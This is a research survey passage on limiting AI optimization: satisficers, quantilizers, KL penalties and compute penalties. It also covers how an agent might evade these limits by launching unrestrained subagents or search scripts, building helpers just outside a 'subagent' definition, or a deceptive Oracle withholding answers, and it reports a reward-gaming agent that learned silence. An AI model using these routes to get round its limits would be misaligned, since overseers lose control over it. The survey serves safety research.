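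The word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong, because the four steps show that a satisficer is permitted to build a maximizer, but not that it has to. Armstrong (2017), in *Agents that don't become maximisers*, traces this to the difference between > and ≥. A maximizer chooses plan $p$ over plan $q$ if $p$ has strictly higher expected utility. A satisficer accepts any plan that clears its threshold, so if it accepts $q$, it also accepts $p$. A satisficer with any acceptable plan will therefore accept whatever a maximizer would choose, but a maximizer won't choose every plan a satisficer would accept.

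Whether a satisficer acts on this permission depends on how it searches for a plan. If it considers its own ordinary plans first and stops at the first that works, it may never build a helper, but if it considers the easiest plans first, it may start by building one. The fourth step relies on the unstated assumption that the satisficer searches in something like the second way, which is reasonable for agents that people train to finish tasks quickly.

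### The game show

BruceyB, a commenter on Armstrong's post, described a case in which permission does become a requirement. Sally the Satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses.

Sally knows that she will take the 9, because they meet her target. Her expected result is therefore

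$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 9 = 8.5$$

which is below the target. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and expect $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 = 9$. Before the toss, then, the only way for Sally to meet her target is to turn herself into something that will refuse the 9.

The problem arises because Sally applies the threshold separately at each decision. If she could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, she would plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer. One commenter in the thread disagreed, because when several strategies meet the threshold, a Sally who commits in advance can still choose among them by her old rule.

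The reply is right, though the example's numbers make this hard to see. The highest expected score in this game is 9, so only the maximizing strategy meets a target of 9. With a target of 8.7, Sally would still fall short by always taking the 9, but she could meet the target by refusing the 9 in 40% of cases. She would have to change her strategy without becoming a maximizer. The case also depends on using a threshold. If utility were capped at 9 instead, holding out for 10 would gain nothing, and both strategies would be worth 8.5.

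Something similar happens to the engineer's agent without self-modification. The best of five configurations averages about 83.4% on the validation examples, which is below an 85% target. A satisficer with that target can't accept the modest plan of trying five configurations, but it can accept the sweep. A target slightly too high for the agent's own permitted work can thus make delegation the only acceptable choice, and whoever sets the target may not know in advance that it is too high.

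### Capping the utility, and helpers that keep running

Several people in the same thread objected that Armstrong had chosen the wrong definition. They argued that if the agent's values include being satisfied, so that its utility stops rising at 9, it has no motive to become an agent that wants more than 9. Armstrong answered that such an agent is just a maximizer with a bounded utility function. Satisficers tend to become maximizers under his definition and already are maximizers under the objectors' definition, and Armstrong thought the remaining dispute was only about words.

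The dispute matters more for delegation than that suggests, because the two agents would build different helpers. A capped agent has a reason to start a helper that makes it more likely that there will be nine paperclips, but no reason to start one that makes endless paperclips, especially if that helper's gambles could lose the first nine. When a commenter proposed penalizing any excess over nine, Armstrong replied that the agent would take over the universe to check that there were exactly nine.

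Requiring an agent to stay satisfied doesn't work either. Armstrong considered a satisficer that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold. Once satisfied, it could blind itself or switch itself off, because it would then receive no new information that could lower the estimate.

Tim Tyler, another commenter, thought the argument had missed the real danger, which is that a satisficer can create a maximizer without becoming one. A simple way to meet a target is often to build a maximizing "minion" that gathers resources, and the minion may carry on after the target is met. Tyler's *Stopping Superintelligence* treats this as a problem with switching machines off, since a machine can stop when told to while its many helpers and subcontractors continue the original task.

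Tyler's remedy is for the machine to count the machines it builds as parts of its own body and switch them off when it shuts down. It should also keep track of its subcontractors and tell them to stop. Before shutting down, it should enter a quiet state in which its utility depends on not doing its previous work, which gives it a motive to call off its helpers. Tyler thought these steps would be "pretty effective", though not free of risk.

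For a sweep, this is nearly routine. The agent keeps a list of the jobs it started and ends them once one configuration reaches 85%. But this doesn't limit how large the sweep gets before then, and it only covers helpers on the list. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong explains why the list is hard to write for a capable AI. Creating a powerful subagent serves many goals and evades many restrictions, such as a cap on the resources the AI itself uses. If the definition of "subagent" is imperfect, the AI therefore has a reason to build something that falls slightly outside it.

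Tyler also points out that planning to shut an agent down creates a problem whether or not the agent cares about what happens afterward. If it cares, it has a motive to leave helpers behind to manage that period, and if it doesn't, it can push its problems past the deadline, like a factory that stores waste in barrels designed to last until the factory closes.

### Approving of a limit and insisting on it

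The difference between permitted and required applies more generally to any limit on optimization. A property of an agent is reflectively consistent if the agent would approve of building a successor that shares it, and reflectively stable if the agent would build only successors that share it. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* gives threshold satisficing as an example of a property that is consistent but not stable. A threshold satisficer would approve of building another satisficer, but it may equally approve of building a maximizer. A paperclip maximizer's desire for paperclips, by contrast, is stable, because a successor that wanted something else would make fewer of them.

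(Stability isn't a virtue in itself. A stable bad goal is worse than an unstable one.)

Armstrong (2017), in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, goes further and says that satisficers are not consistent, because in some situations a satisficer prefers becoming a maximizer to staying as it is. Sally is in such a situation. Yudkowsky's claim holds whenever another satisficer would also reach the threshold, and fails when only a different kind of agent would.

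Delegation needs the stronger property because an agent that is only consistent might not pass its limit on to a subagent, so the person who set the limit can't rely on it. No coding agent meets the conditions that LessWrong's entry sets for being sure a satisficer will stay mild, which are that it runs fixed, known algorithms and builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator.

It is less clear how much this matters for language models. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) wrote that problems of reflective stability weren't obviously present in the models of the time, though they proposed a way the problems might appear later. They also wrote that researchers disagreed about whether anyone had to solve these problems before safely delegating intellectual work to AI. Their concern is an AI that disables its own safeguards when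 it has the option. But an agent can start an unbounded search by writing a sweep, without disabling anything or considering its own design.

### Aiming for a range

If the weakness of a threshold is that every better plan also clears it, an obvious repair is to add an upper bound. Armstrong's "doubly bounded satisficer" seeks plans for which

$$q \le \mathbb{E}[U] \le r$$

In general this agent won't turn itself into a maximizer of $U$, because a maximizer might overshoot $r$.

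Armstrong's illustration has two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, of which the agent picks one as its utility. If the allowed range is a sliver around 1/2, picking at random works. If it is a sliver around 2/3, the agent has to maximize after all, since 2/3 is the average of the larger number. For some values in between, a good policy is to take the larger number when both exceed 1/2 and otherwise to pick at random, which no natural utility function would recommend. (That policy averages 25/48. Armstrong's figure of 19/48 is an arithmetic slip.)

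This design can lead to odd behaviour. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, an agent has three actions worth 0, 5 and 10, loses one of them at random, and aims for an expected value between 4 and 6. The only deterministic policies that achieve this have circular preferences, such as 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0. If the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11 instead, the agent has an incentive to rewrite itself before it learns which one is gone, because it can't reach the range if only 0 and 4 are left. The agent may also avoid information. If it aims to keep its belief in something near 50%, it has a reason not to watch a videotape that would settle the matter.

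So the agent doesn't become a maximizer, but it is "highly unstable", as Armstrong says in the comments. He also admits a larger failure, which is that the agent can choose randomly between an extreme plan and a useless one. For example, a 90% chance of a ruthlessly optimized success and a 10% chance of nothing can give an expected utility between 0.8 and 1. In the engineer's case, the agent doesn't even need to randomize. If it wants a validation score between 84% and 86%, it can train a million configurations and submit one that scores 85%, because the upper bound limits the submitted score but not the search.

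Aspiration-based designs are a more careful version of the same idea. SatisfIA, a volunteer research project, studies agents that try to make an expected total equal a chosen value. At each step, the agent calculates the lowest and highest totals it could still reach, picks one action that would undershoot the target and one that would overshoot it, and randomizes between them. For example, if a shopper wants four apples on average but can only buy one or two packs of three, they buy two packs a third of the time and one pack the rest of the time.

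The danger is that a crude agent of this kind could meet its goal on average by mixing extremes. Asked for a pre-industrial climate, it might randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA's algorithm therefore mixes intermediate actions. When a looser goal leaves it more choice, it favours actions that look safe by general criteria, such as causing little change. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to goals that involve several measures at once, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. It proves that the agent meets any feasible goal in expectation, given a correct model of its environment.

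The proof doesn't cover the agent's helpers. In SatisfIA's framework, an action can be giving a subtask to another agent, which is treated as part of the environment. The total can then match the target exactly even if the helper maximizes without limit. The project acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might "outsource" maximization, but considers a rule against this out of scope.

### Using an optimizer that nobody trusts

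In *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024), Fischer, a member of the SatisfIA team, instead assumes that a powerful helper already exists and asks how to get something useful from it. The helper, called the Oracle, takes a description of a problem and returns a solution. It is very good at this, but it may also choose its solution to serve a purpose of its own.

The method is to request an acceptable answer, rather than the best one, from a randomly chosen part of the space of answers. Let $S$ be the set of acceptable answers and $D$ the part of $S$ that is dangerous.

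1. Write a test that recognizes acceptable answers.
2. Choose a number $m$ that is much larger than the size of $D$ but smaller than the size of $S$.
3. Draw a random hash function, a rule that assigns every possible answer to one of $m$ bins, each with equal probability.
4. Ask the Oracle for an acceptable answer that falls in bin 0.
5. Check that the answer passes the test and falls in that bin, and discard it if it doesn't.

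Each answer has a 1 in $m$ chance of landing in bin 0, so the probability that any dangerous answer lands there is at most $|D|/m$. Fischer shows that the probability that no acceptable answer lands there is less than $m/|S|$. Suppose there are $10^{18}$ acceptable answers, a million of them dangerous, and $m$ is $10^{12}$. The chance that bin 0 contains a dangerous answer is at most one in a million, and so is the chance that it contains no acceptable one. On average, the Oracle has a million acceptable answers to choose from. If $m$ is close to the size of $S$, it has only about one, and the result resembles a random draw from all the acceptable answers, which is roughly what a quantilizer does.

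This scheme is attractive as a limit on delegated optimization because it applies however the Oracle found the answer. Even if the Oracle started a thousand subagents, the bin would constrain them all. The scheme limits how freely the Oracle can choose but makes it search harder, since only one acceptable answer in $m$ will do. Fischer suggests that a smaller $m$ may be enough for an Oracle of limited ability, if a dangerous answer in the bin becomes too hard for it to find.

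Choosing at random among "good enough" answers is safe only if dangerous answers are rare. Fischer expects them to be rare because an answer that also advances a hidden goal must be highly optimized for that goal, and highly optimized things are rare. Gwern, a commenter, disagreed, arguing that plans are often dangerous because of what they leave out. An innocent plan to cure cancer might set up a database with its default password, and intruders could then copy the Oracle and remove its safeguards. Most plans would contain some security hole like this, so choosing one at random wouldn't avoid the danger.

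Fischer replied that this is ordinary computer security, easier than defending against a superhuman adversary, and that the Oracle can stay offline while another machine carries out its plan. Gwern answered that people had connected language models to the internet anyway. Both points seem right. The scheme protects against the Oracle deliberately selecting a dangerous answer, but not against dangers that are common among acceptable answers. Another commenter doubted that dangerous answers are rare for very ambitious tasks, and Fischer restricts the method to goals that most acceptable answers would achieve safely.

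Choosing $m$ is also hard because nobody knows the sizes of $S$ and $D$. If the Oracle returns nothing, lowering $m$ and asking again is risky, since a deceptive Oracle could withhold answers until $m$ is low enough to let a dangerous one through. Fischer proposes comparing several Oracles, which helps unless they all follow the same strategy. Even the choice of whether to answer gives the Oracle one bit of influence per question. Fischer calls the method a last resort and would prefer that nobody built such an Oracle.

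A coding agent also differs from the Oracle in that it acts while it searches. It can install software, use the network and start jobs before it returns anything, so a check on the final answer comes too late to prevent those actions.

The scheme would not help the engineer either. About one configuration in 150 reaches 85% on the validation examples, so with $m = 100$ the agent would have to train about 15,000 configurations to find one that is both acceptable and in the right bin, and its score would still be due to luck.

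## Agents that choose at random among good actions

Fischer's scheme for using an untrusted optimizer is safe only if dangerous answers are rare among acceptable ones, and nobody knows how rare they are. A quantilizer also chooses at random among good options, drawing from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of a base distribution of actions that trusted people ordinarily take. But its danger is measured against that ordinary behavior, which people can observe.

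Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes the design as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The score directs the agent towards useful results, and the base distribution keeps its methods fairly normal.

### A cap on every action

Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the base distribution and $U(a)$ its proxy score. The agent ranks the actions by $U$ and keeps the top ones until their base probabilities add up to $q$. It then draws one of these in proportion to $D$. Since the kept actions had a total probability of $q$, each probability grows by a factor of $1/q$:

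$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An action on the boundary gets the remaining probability, which is never more than $D(a)/q$. With $q = 1$, the agent imitates the base. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that can only choose among actions the base sometimes takes.

No action, then, becomes more than $1/q$ times likelier than it was. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be any cost of an action that the proxy leaves out. The expected cost satisfies

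$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]$$

Suppose the base contains 10,000 equally likely plans, one of which would do $1 million in damage. Picking a plan at random has an expected cost of $100. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the 1,000 best-scoring plans, so if the harmful plan is among them, the expected cost is $1,000. A maximizer would choose the harmful plan every time if it had the highest score.

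The bound holds for every possible cost, so nobody has to know what the proxy left out. No other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected proxy score. If a rule makes some action 20 times likelier than it is in the base, all of the hidden cost might come from that action, and the expected cost would then be 20 times the base's. A rule can therefore guarantee a factor of ten only if it makes no action more than ten times likelier, and the highest-scoring rule within that limit makes the top-scoring actions ten times likelier.

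Best-of-n selection has a similar cap, because choosing the best of ten draws can't make any action more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. With the same tenfold cap, though, the best of ten draws lands on average at the 91st percentile of the base distribution, below the 95th percentile average for a 0.1-quantilizer.

### Where quantilizing helped

The derivation assumes that the proxy leaves out only costs. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined proxies that can also leave out benefits. In Carey's setting, true performance is the proxy reward plus a hidden reward, and the base distribution consists of human demonstrations whose hidden reward averages at least $-k$.

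If the hidden part of the reward can only subtract, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its average proxy score minus $k/q$. With a suitable $q$, no strategy has a better guarantee. If the hidden part can also add without limit, the guarantee disappears, because quantilizing may discard the demonstrations that made the average acceptable. Suppose nine demonstrations in ten have a hidden reward of +10 and the tenth has −90, so the average is zero. If the tenth also has the highest proxy score, a 0.1-quantilizer always copies it.

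Something similar could easily happen with code. Careful programmers do useful work that validation accuracy doesn't measure, such as checking for mislabelled data, and an agent that imitates only the highest-scoring sessions may learn to skip it. Carey shows that only plain imitation has any guarantee when hidden gains and losses are both unbounded. When only the losses are bounded, the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or plain imitation, never from a quantilizer in between.

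Carey also tested the method on three games with deliberately flawed proxies. The quantilizers were neural networks that imitated the top-scoring human demonstrations.

| Game | Proxy | What the optimizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at $q = 0.01$, little or no better at larger $q$ |
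| Video Pinball | In-game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the optimizers in all three games, but beat plain imitation in only one. The theory offers a guarantee only for Video Pinball, where the hidden reward never exceeds zero, but the quantilizers did not beat imitation there. Carey notes two sources of error that the theory ignores: the quantilizers saw only samples from the base distribution, and they only approximated the behaviour they were supposed to copy. Small values of $q$ also leave little data to learn from. In Hopper, a $q$ of 1% would leave about 38 of the 3,835 demonstrations.

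An earlier experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) used a grid with a few goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learning algorithm got stuck on the corrupt tile. A quantilizing agent collected a similar displayed reward and a much higher true one, though its results varied more from run to run. Its best setting depended on the number of goal tiles, which a designer might not know in advance.

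### When sweeps are already normal

Suppose programmers who get the engineer's request launch a sweep 5% of the time, and sweeps score better than anything else they try. A 0.1-quantilizer keeps the top 10% of the base distribution, half of which is sweeps, so it launches a sweep 50% of the time. At $q = 0.05$, it always launches one.

The cost guarantee still holds, because the cost of an action includes everything the action causes. The cost of launching the script therefore includes the thousand training runs and the engineer's misplaced confidence in the winner. If each sweep does $200 of hidden harm on average and nothing else does any, the base's expected cost is $10 per request and the quantilizer's is at most $100. This guarantee has an advantage over a limit on the agent's own reasoning, because nobody has to decide whether the script's search belongs to the agent.

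But the guarantee only limits the agent's harm relative to the base's. If the base includes many sweeps, ten times its harm could be a lot. The cap also doesn't apply to the search inside the script.

Quantilizing is more useful against kinds of delegation that people rarely attempt. If one programmer in 10,000 would respond to the request by renting a whole data centre, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 1,000 requests, and it never takes an action that has zero probability in the base distribution.

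How much the agent is restrained therefore depends heavily on the choice of base. Programmers who have heard the five-attempt rule would presumably launch fewer sweeps than those who haven't, so a base drawn from the first group would restrain the agent more. A base drawn from the logs of coding agents would restrain it less, since sweeps would look routine in the logs of an agent like SkyPilot's.

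A base can also become outdated even if its probabilities don't change. For example, starting a subagent is harmless if subagents are weak. If a much stronger model later runs behind the same command, the agent's expected harm is still at most ten times the base's, but the base is more dangerous than when it was measured.

Finally, the guarantee covers the action the agent chooses, but not the work of ranking the alternatives. This is not a problem if the agent can predict which plans will score well. But if it ranks classifiers by training them and testing them on the validation examples, it has already run a sweep before it chooses.

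### One choice or many

A coding agent makes hundreds of choices in a session, and the guarantee depends on whether it quantilizes once over the whole plan or separately at each step. Suppose the base programmers rent extra machines one time in ten, remove a script's time limit one time in ten, and let the script restart itself one time in ten, all independently. They do all three in one session out of 1,000. An agent that quantilizes over whole plans with $q = 0.1$ can raise the probability of doing all three to at most 1%. If it quantilizes each step with the same $q$, it can take each of the three steps every time, so all three can happen in every session.

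In general, $T$ separately quantilized steps can make a sequence of actions up to

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}$$

times likelier than in the base. Even a mild $q = 0.5$ allows a factor of 1,024 after ten steps. To keep the total factor at 10 over 100 steps, each step would need $q \approx 0.977$, which means discarding only the worst 2.3% of options each time. That is barely different from imitation.

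The bound doesn't always weaken this badly. If the harm of each step depends on that step alone, and earlier steps don't affect what later ones can do, the harms add up and the total stays within $1/q$ times the base's total. The large factor applies to harms that need a particular combination of steps. Harm from delegation is often of this kind, because writing a search script, getting a large allocation of processors and leaving the job unattended may each be harmless alone.

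According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Carey avoids the problem by treating a whole policy, a rule for acting throughout the game, as a single action. A coding agent would then have to compare policies for entire sessions, including how each policy would respond to errors and test results, and someone would need a trustworthy base distribution over those policies.

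Using several quantilizers raises the same problem. If an agent starts twenty subagents that each quantilize independently, a given combination of their actions can be up to $(1/q)^{20}$ times as likely as it is under a base distribution of twenty independent programmers.

### Whether a quantilizer would build another quantilizer

Researchers disagree about whether a quantilizer would keep its limits when it rewrites itself or builds other agents. LessWrong's entry on mild optimization describes quantilizing as possible progress towards a reflectively stable limit, meaning one that an agent has reason to keep in whatever it builds. Its main argument is that a quantilizer "isn't just as happy" to rewrite itself as a maximizer or to build a stronger optimizer. But Demski and Garrabrant write in *Embedded Agency* that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilizing when it improves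 itself or builds new agents.

The two accounts assume different things about what the agent ranks. In LessWrong's version, the agent ranks outcomes relative to what would happen if it did nothing. It behaves as if an adversary could make any outcome terrible, as long as doing nothing remains tolerable on average. The adversary can do the most damage with outcomes that were very unlikely to begin with, so the agent avoids making any one of them likely.

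This would cover a helper's work. If the default is to try one random configuration, the chance of a validation score of 85% or more is about one in 150. An outcome quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ can raise that chance to at most one in 15. Launching the 1,000-configuration sweep would make such a score almost certain, so the agent can't simply launch it, even if a helper does the searching.

Even so, the agent could use a maximizer as its helper instead of a quantilizer. It could draw a target at random from the permitted outcomes and give it to the maximizer. The distribution of results would still stay within the cap if the maximizer hit its targets without side effects. This version also needs a default distribution over outcomes, which is hard to choose. Another drawback, noted in LessWrong's entry, is that the agent will deliberately fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very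 improbable by default.

Demski and Garrabrant's claim fits an agent that ranks its own actions, as in Taylor's definition. Building a helper is then one more action ranked by its score. Suppose the base distribution gives a 4% probability to starting a restrained helper and 1% to starting an unrestrained one, which scores highest of all. A 0.1-quantilizer starts the unrestrained helper 10% of the time, and a 0.01-quantilizer always does. Neither quantilizer scores a helper higher for being restrained.

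In its announcement, MIRI argues more narrowly that maximizing is often a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize, and that an agent will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is "bizarre" under its base distribution. That's true for actions that are rare enough. But the protection depends on the base distribution, so it weakens as delegation becomes more common there.

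The two sides are compatible once these assumptions are stated. An action quantilizer is less likely than a satisficer to build a maximizer if doing so is rare in its base distribution, because a satisficer has no cap on that probability. The quantilizer is still not reflectively stable, since under its rule it can build unrestrained helpers and is more likely to do so whenever they score well.

### Short outputs and large searches

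Another way to see how much a quantilizer can delegate is to compare it with a perfect optimizer that can output only $n$ bits. Up to a constant number of bits, a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-n}$ performs about as well. This result assumes that strategies are computer programs and that the base distribution favours short ones, giving a program of $\ell$ bits a probability of roughly $2^{-\ell}$.

1. The quantilizer does at least as well. The best strategy that fits in $n$ bits has a base probability of at least $2^{-(n+c)}$, for some constant $c$. If the agent keeps only the top $2^{-(n+c)}$ of the base, everything it keeps is therefore at least as good as that strategy.
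2. The optimizer does about as well. Use a pseudorandom number generator, a fixed program whose output looks random, to produce a long list of strategies sampled from the base. About one in $2^n$ belongs to the top $2^{-n}$, so one will almost certainly appear within the first few multiples of $2^n$ entries. Writing down its position takes about $n$ bits, and the instruction to run the strategy at that position takes a constant number more. The optimizer can therefore name a strategy from the quantilizer's top fraction, and whatever it actually chooses scores at least as well.

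So a 0.1-quantilizer is comparable to an optimizer with 3.3 bits of output beyond the constant, and a quantilizer with $q = 10^{-6}$ is comparable to an optimizer with about 20 bits beyond it.

Even twenty bits can make a large difference, because the length of a program puts no useful limit on how much work it does. Changing 1,000 to 1,000,000 in the engineer's script adds three characters and multiplies the number of training runs by a thousand. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) models present-day agents as a fixed language model that writes program descriptions for a general-purpose computer to run. A limit on what the model writes restricts these descriptions but not how much the computer can search.

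How serious this objection to quantilizers is depends on the base distribution. A command that erases a disk may be only a dozen characters long, but careful programmers almost never run it. A quantilizer whose base distribution is the behavior of careful programmers could therefore hardly ever choose that command, even though an optimizer limited to short outputs could easily choose it.

For such a base, the relevant length is the number of bits needed to pick an action out of ordinary behaviour, $\log_2 (1/D(a))$. A sweep that programmers launch 5% of the time takes 4.3 bits, however much searching the sweep itself does. A 0.1-quantilizer has only 3.3 bits, one too few, so it launches the sweep only half the time.

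### Staying close to a trusted model

Nobody has a list of the probabilities of everything a good programmer might do, so *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes using a language model trained on human writing as the base distribution, with a prompt that asks for the plan of a good and capable person. A simple approximation is to sample $1/q$ plans and keep the best. This takes a lot of compute for the little selection it adds. It also gets riskier as $q$ shrinks, because the rarer samples include plans written as if by someone other than the person the prompt describes, or even by a deceptive AI. A commenter on the proposal considered flaws in the training data a bigger danger than the filtering. In a reply to a reader on Forethought's newsletter, an author who has proposed risk-averse AIs said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

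When AI developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they commonly penalize its KL divergence from the model they started with. This resembles quantilizing but offers weaker protection, because KL divergence is an average over actions, while a quantilizer caps how much it can raise the probability of any action. A 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of at most ln 10, about 2.3 nats. An agent limited only to that divergence could raise a one-in-a-million action to a probability of about 20%, while the quantilizer could raise it only to one in 100,000.

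Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a further weakness when the base is an imitation of trusted people instead of the people themselves. A careful imitator can't rule out behaviour in situations it has never seen, so it gives some probability to things those people would never do. An agent trained for reward can then exploit that probability. Their proof uses an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives shorter programs more weight:

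1. Take any hypothesis that fits the data. There is a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then searches for a high-scoring policy and follows it.
2. The variant needs only a little extra code, for the search, the score and a description of the event. Call the extra length $\Delta$ bits.
3. The event has never happened, so the data can't count against the variant. It keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original hypothesis's weight.
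4. When the event occurs, the agent can switch to the searched-for policy at a total KL cost of at most about $\Delta$ bits, however long it continues afterwards.

The easy way around the limit is again a short program that runs a large search. More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows extremely slowly. A coding agent given a new tool or a larger cluster is in roughly this position, since past programmers' behaviour doesn't show what they would refuse to do with it.

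Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was a second model's score of how positive the student's replies were. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats relative to Mixtral for the whole episode. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the second model scored as neutral, or 0.5 out of 1. The agent used most of its budget at the start to establish the silence, and very little to maintain it.

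The agent with 10 nats did the same less consistently. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is far from real human behaviour, because $e^{10}$ is about 22,000 and it's hard to believe that even one teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student with silence. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of empty replies. Measuring divergence per word would have made these longer conversations look closer to the base.

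The experiment confirms the central step of the argument, that a simple departure from the base incurs little penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show near-optimal policies to be simple in general. The proof also assumes an ideal imitator, and real language models are not ideal imitators.

Their remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true hypothesis is in the set, an action the person would never take gets a probability of zero, and staying close to the imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the person. When the hypotheses disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator.

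Other work addresses how tight the limit should be. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* suggests drawing a random number of candidates and keeping the best, which approximates the ideal trade-off between proxy reward and closeness to the original model. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, cap the ratio between a new policy's probabilities and a safe policy's, much as a quantilizer does, and set the cap from data. Their method starts with a cap so low that the new policy is nearly identical to the safe one. It then raises the cap as far as it can while keeping a cautious estimate of the risk within the user's tolerance. The estimate is calculated by reweighting the safe policy's past results.

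The test used an artificial problem modeled on designing biological sequences. Without a cap, more than 80% of the model's proposals soon broke the task's rules. A cap kept the violation rate in line with the chosen tolerance, and moderate caps slightly improved the designs, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

The method needs a safe policy to start from, a recorded loss for each past action, and circumstances that don't change. It also controls risk only on average. When an agent delegates to optimization tools, the recorded loss is the hardest requirement to meet. If an inflated validation score causes harm only months later, the recorded loss for launching a sweep is zero, and the calibration will treat sweeps as safe.

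In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) propose an agent that avoids novelty without measuring its distance from a base. The agent expects high rewards from familiar behaviour but rates new options poorly because it believes they could bring a huge loss, $-L$. When its estimate of future reward falls below a threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L$ is large enough, the agent's optimizing part will never trigger an event that has a short, checkable description unless a mentor has triggered it first.

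They also concede that the agent might create a successor without its limits, which a mentor may be unable to stop. Their theorem would rule this out if "starting an unrestrained optimizer" had a short, checkable description and no mentor had ever done it. "Starting a program" is easy to check for, but the theorem doesn't rule it out because mentors who write code do it routinely. "Unrestrained optimizer" is much harder to describe, and it is often hard to tell from a program's code whether it is one.

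## Penalties on an agent's own thinking and influence

A rule against starting an unrestrained optimizer has to define what counts as one. A penalty instead leaves every action open to the agent but lowers its score if it thinks a lot or gains a lot of influence. An agent that maximizes its score then has a reason to search less or limit its influence. This works only if the penalty also covers what the agent's helpers do.

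### Paying for thought

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) proposes penalizing an agent for its thinking. The thinking happens on a physical chip, which is part of the world the agent acts on, so the agent's utility function can refer to it. The agent still maximizes utility, but comparing more plans lowers its utility, so it stops when the likely improvement is smaller than the added penalty. Researchers already do something similar with neural networks. In Alex Graves's adaptive computation time, the network's output determines how likely it is to keep computing, and training penalizes longer computation.

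Kinniment illustrates the idea with a machine that prints tickets. Each ticket costs $c$ and carries a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The player can buy any number of tickets and then cash in only the highest, for a payoff equal to its number.

Suppose the best ticket so far is $b$. Another ticket helps only if its number $u$ is above $b$, so the average gain from buying it is

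$$\int_b^1 (u-b)\,du = \frac{(1-b)^2}{2}$$

The player should stop once this gain is no greater than $c$, which happens when

$$b \ge 1-\sqrt{2c}$$

If a ticket costs 0.02, the player should stop at the first one that scores 0.8 or more. That takes five tickets on average, because one ticket in five scores that high. If a ticket costs more than 0.5, even the first isn't worth buying, and if tickets are free, the player should never stop below 1.

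The player acts like a satisficer with a threshold of 0.8, but has no reason to remove the threshold, because it would lose more than it gained by searching longer. Kinniment suggests that this kind of mildness might therefore be reflectively stable by default.

Now suppose the player has a tool that draws the tickets. The penalty is only 0.0002 per draw, because it covers only the player's own effort. The same formula gives a threshold of 0.98, and the player goes through 50 tickets on average instead of five. If each draw actually uses 0.02 worth of computation, the average search uses 1.00 worth, which is more than an average winning ticket is worth. The player's average penalty for that search is only 0.01.

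The engineer's script, which trains 1,000 configurations, is a more extreme case. Once the agent has written the loop, training another configuration takes no further reasoning, so a penalty on reasoning does not discourage the agent from training more than 1,000.

A commenter on Kinniment's post raised the same problem with copies. An agent that works out how to build a copy of itself without the penalty will probably do so, because it wants only its own thinking to be efficient. The suggestion about reflective stability therefore needs qualifying, since an agent with no reason to rewrite its own utility function still has a good reason to let something else do the thinking.

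### How a crude penalty partly protects itself

Kinniment replied that this was the problem the proposal was meant to address. Nobody is likely to write a penalty without loopholes, but even a crude penalty might make the agent less likely to use them. Until the agent delegates, the penalty still applies to its thinking, so it tends to take the first plan that is good enough. If few of the good-enough plans involve delegation, it will probably choose one that doesn't.

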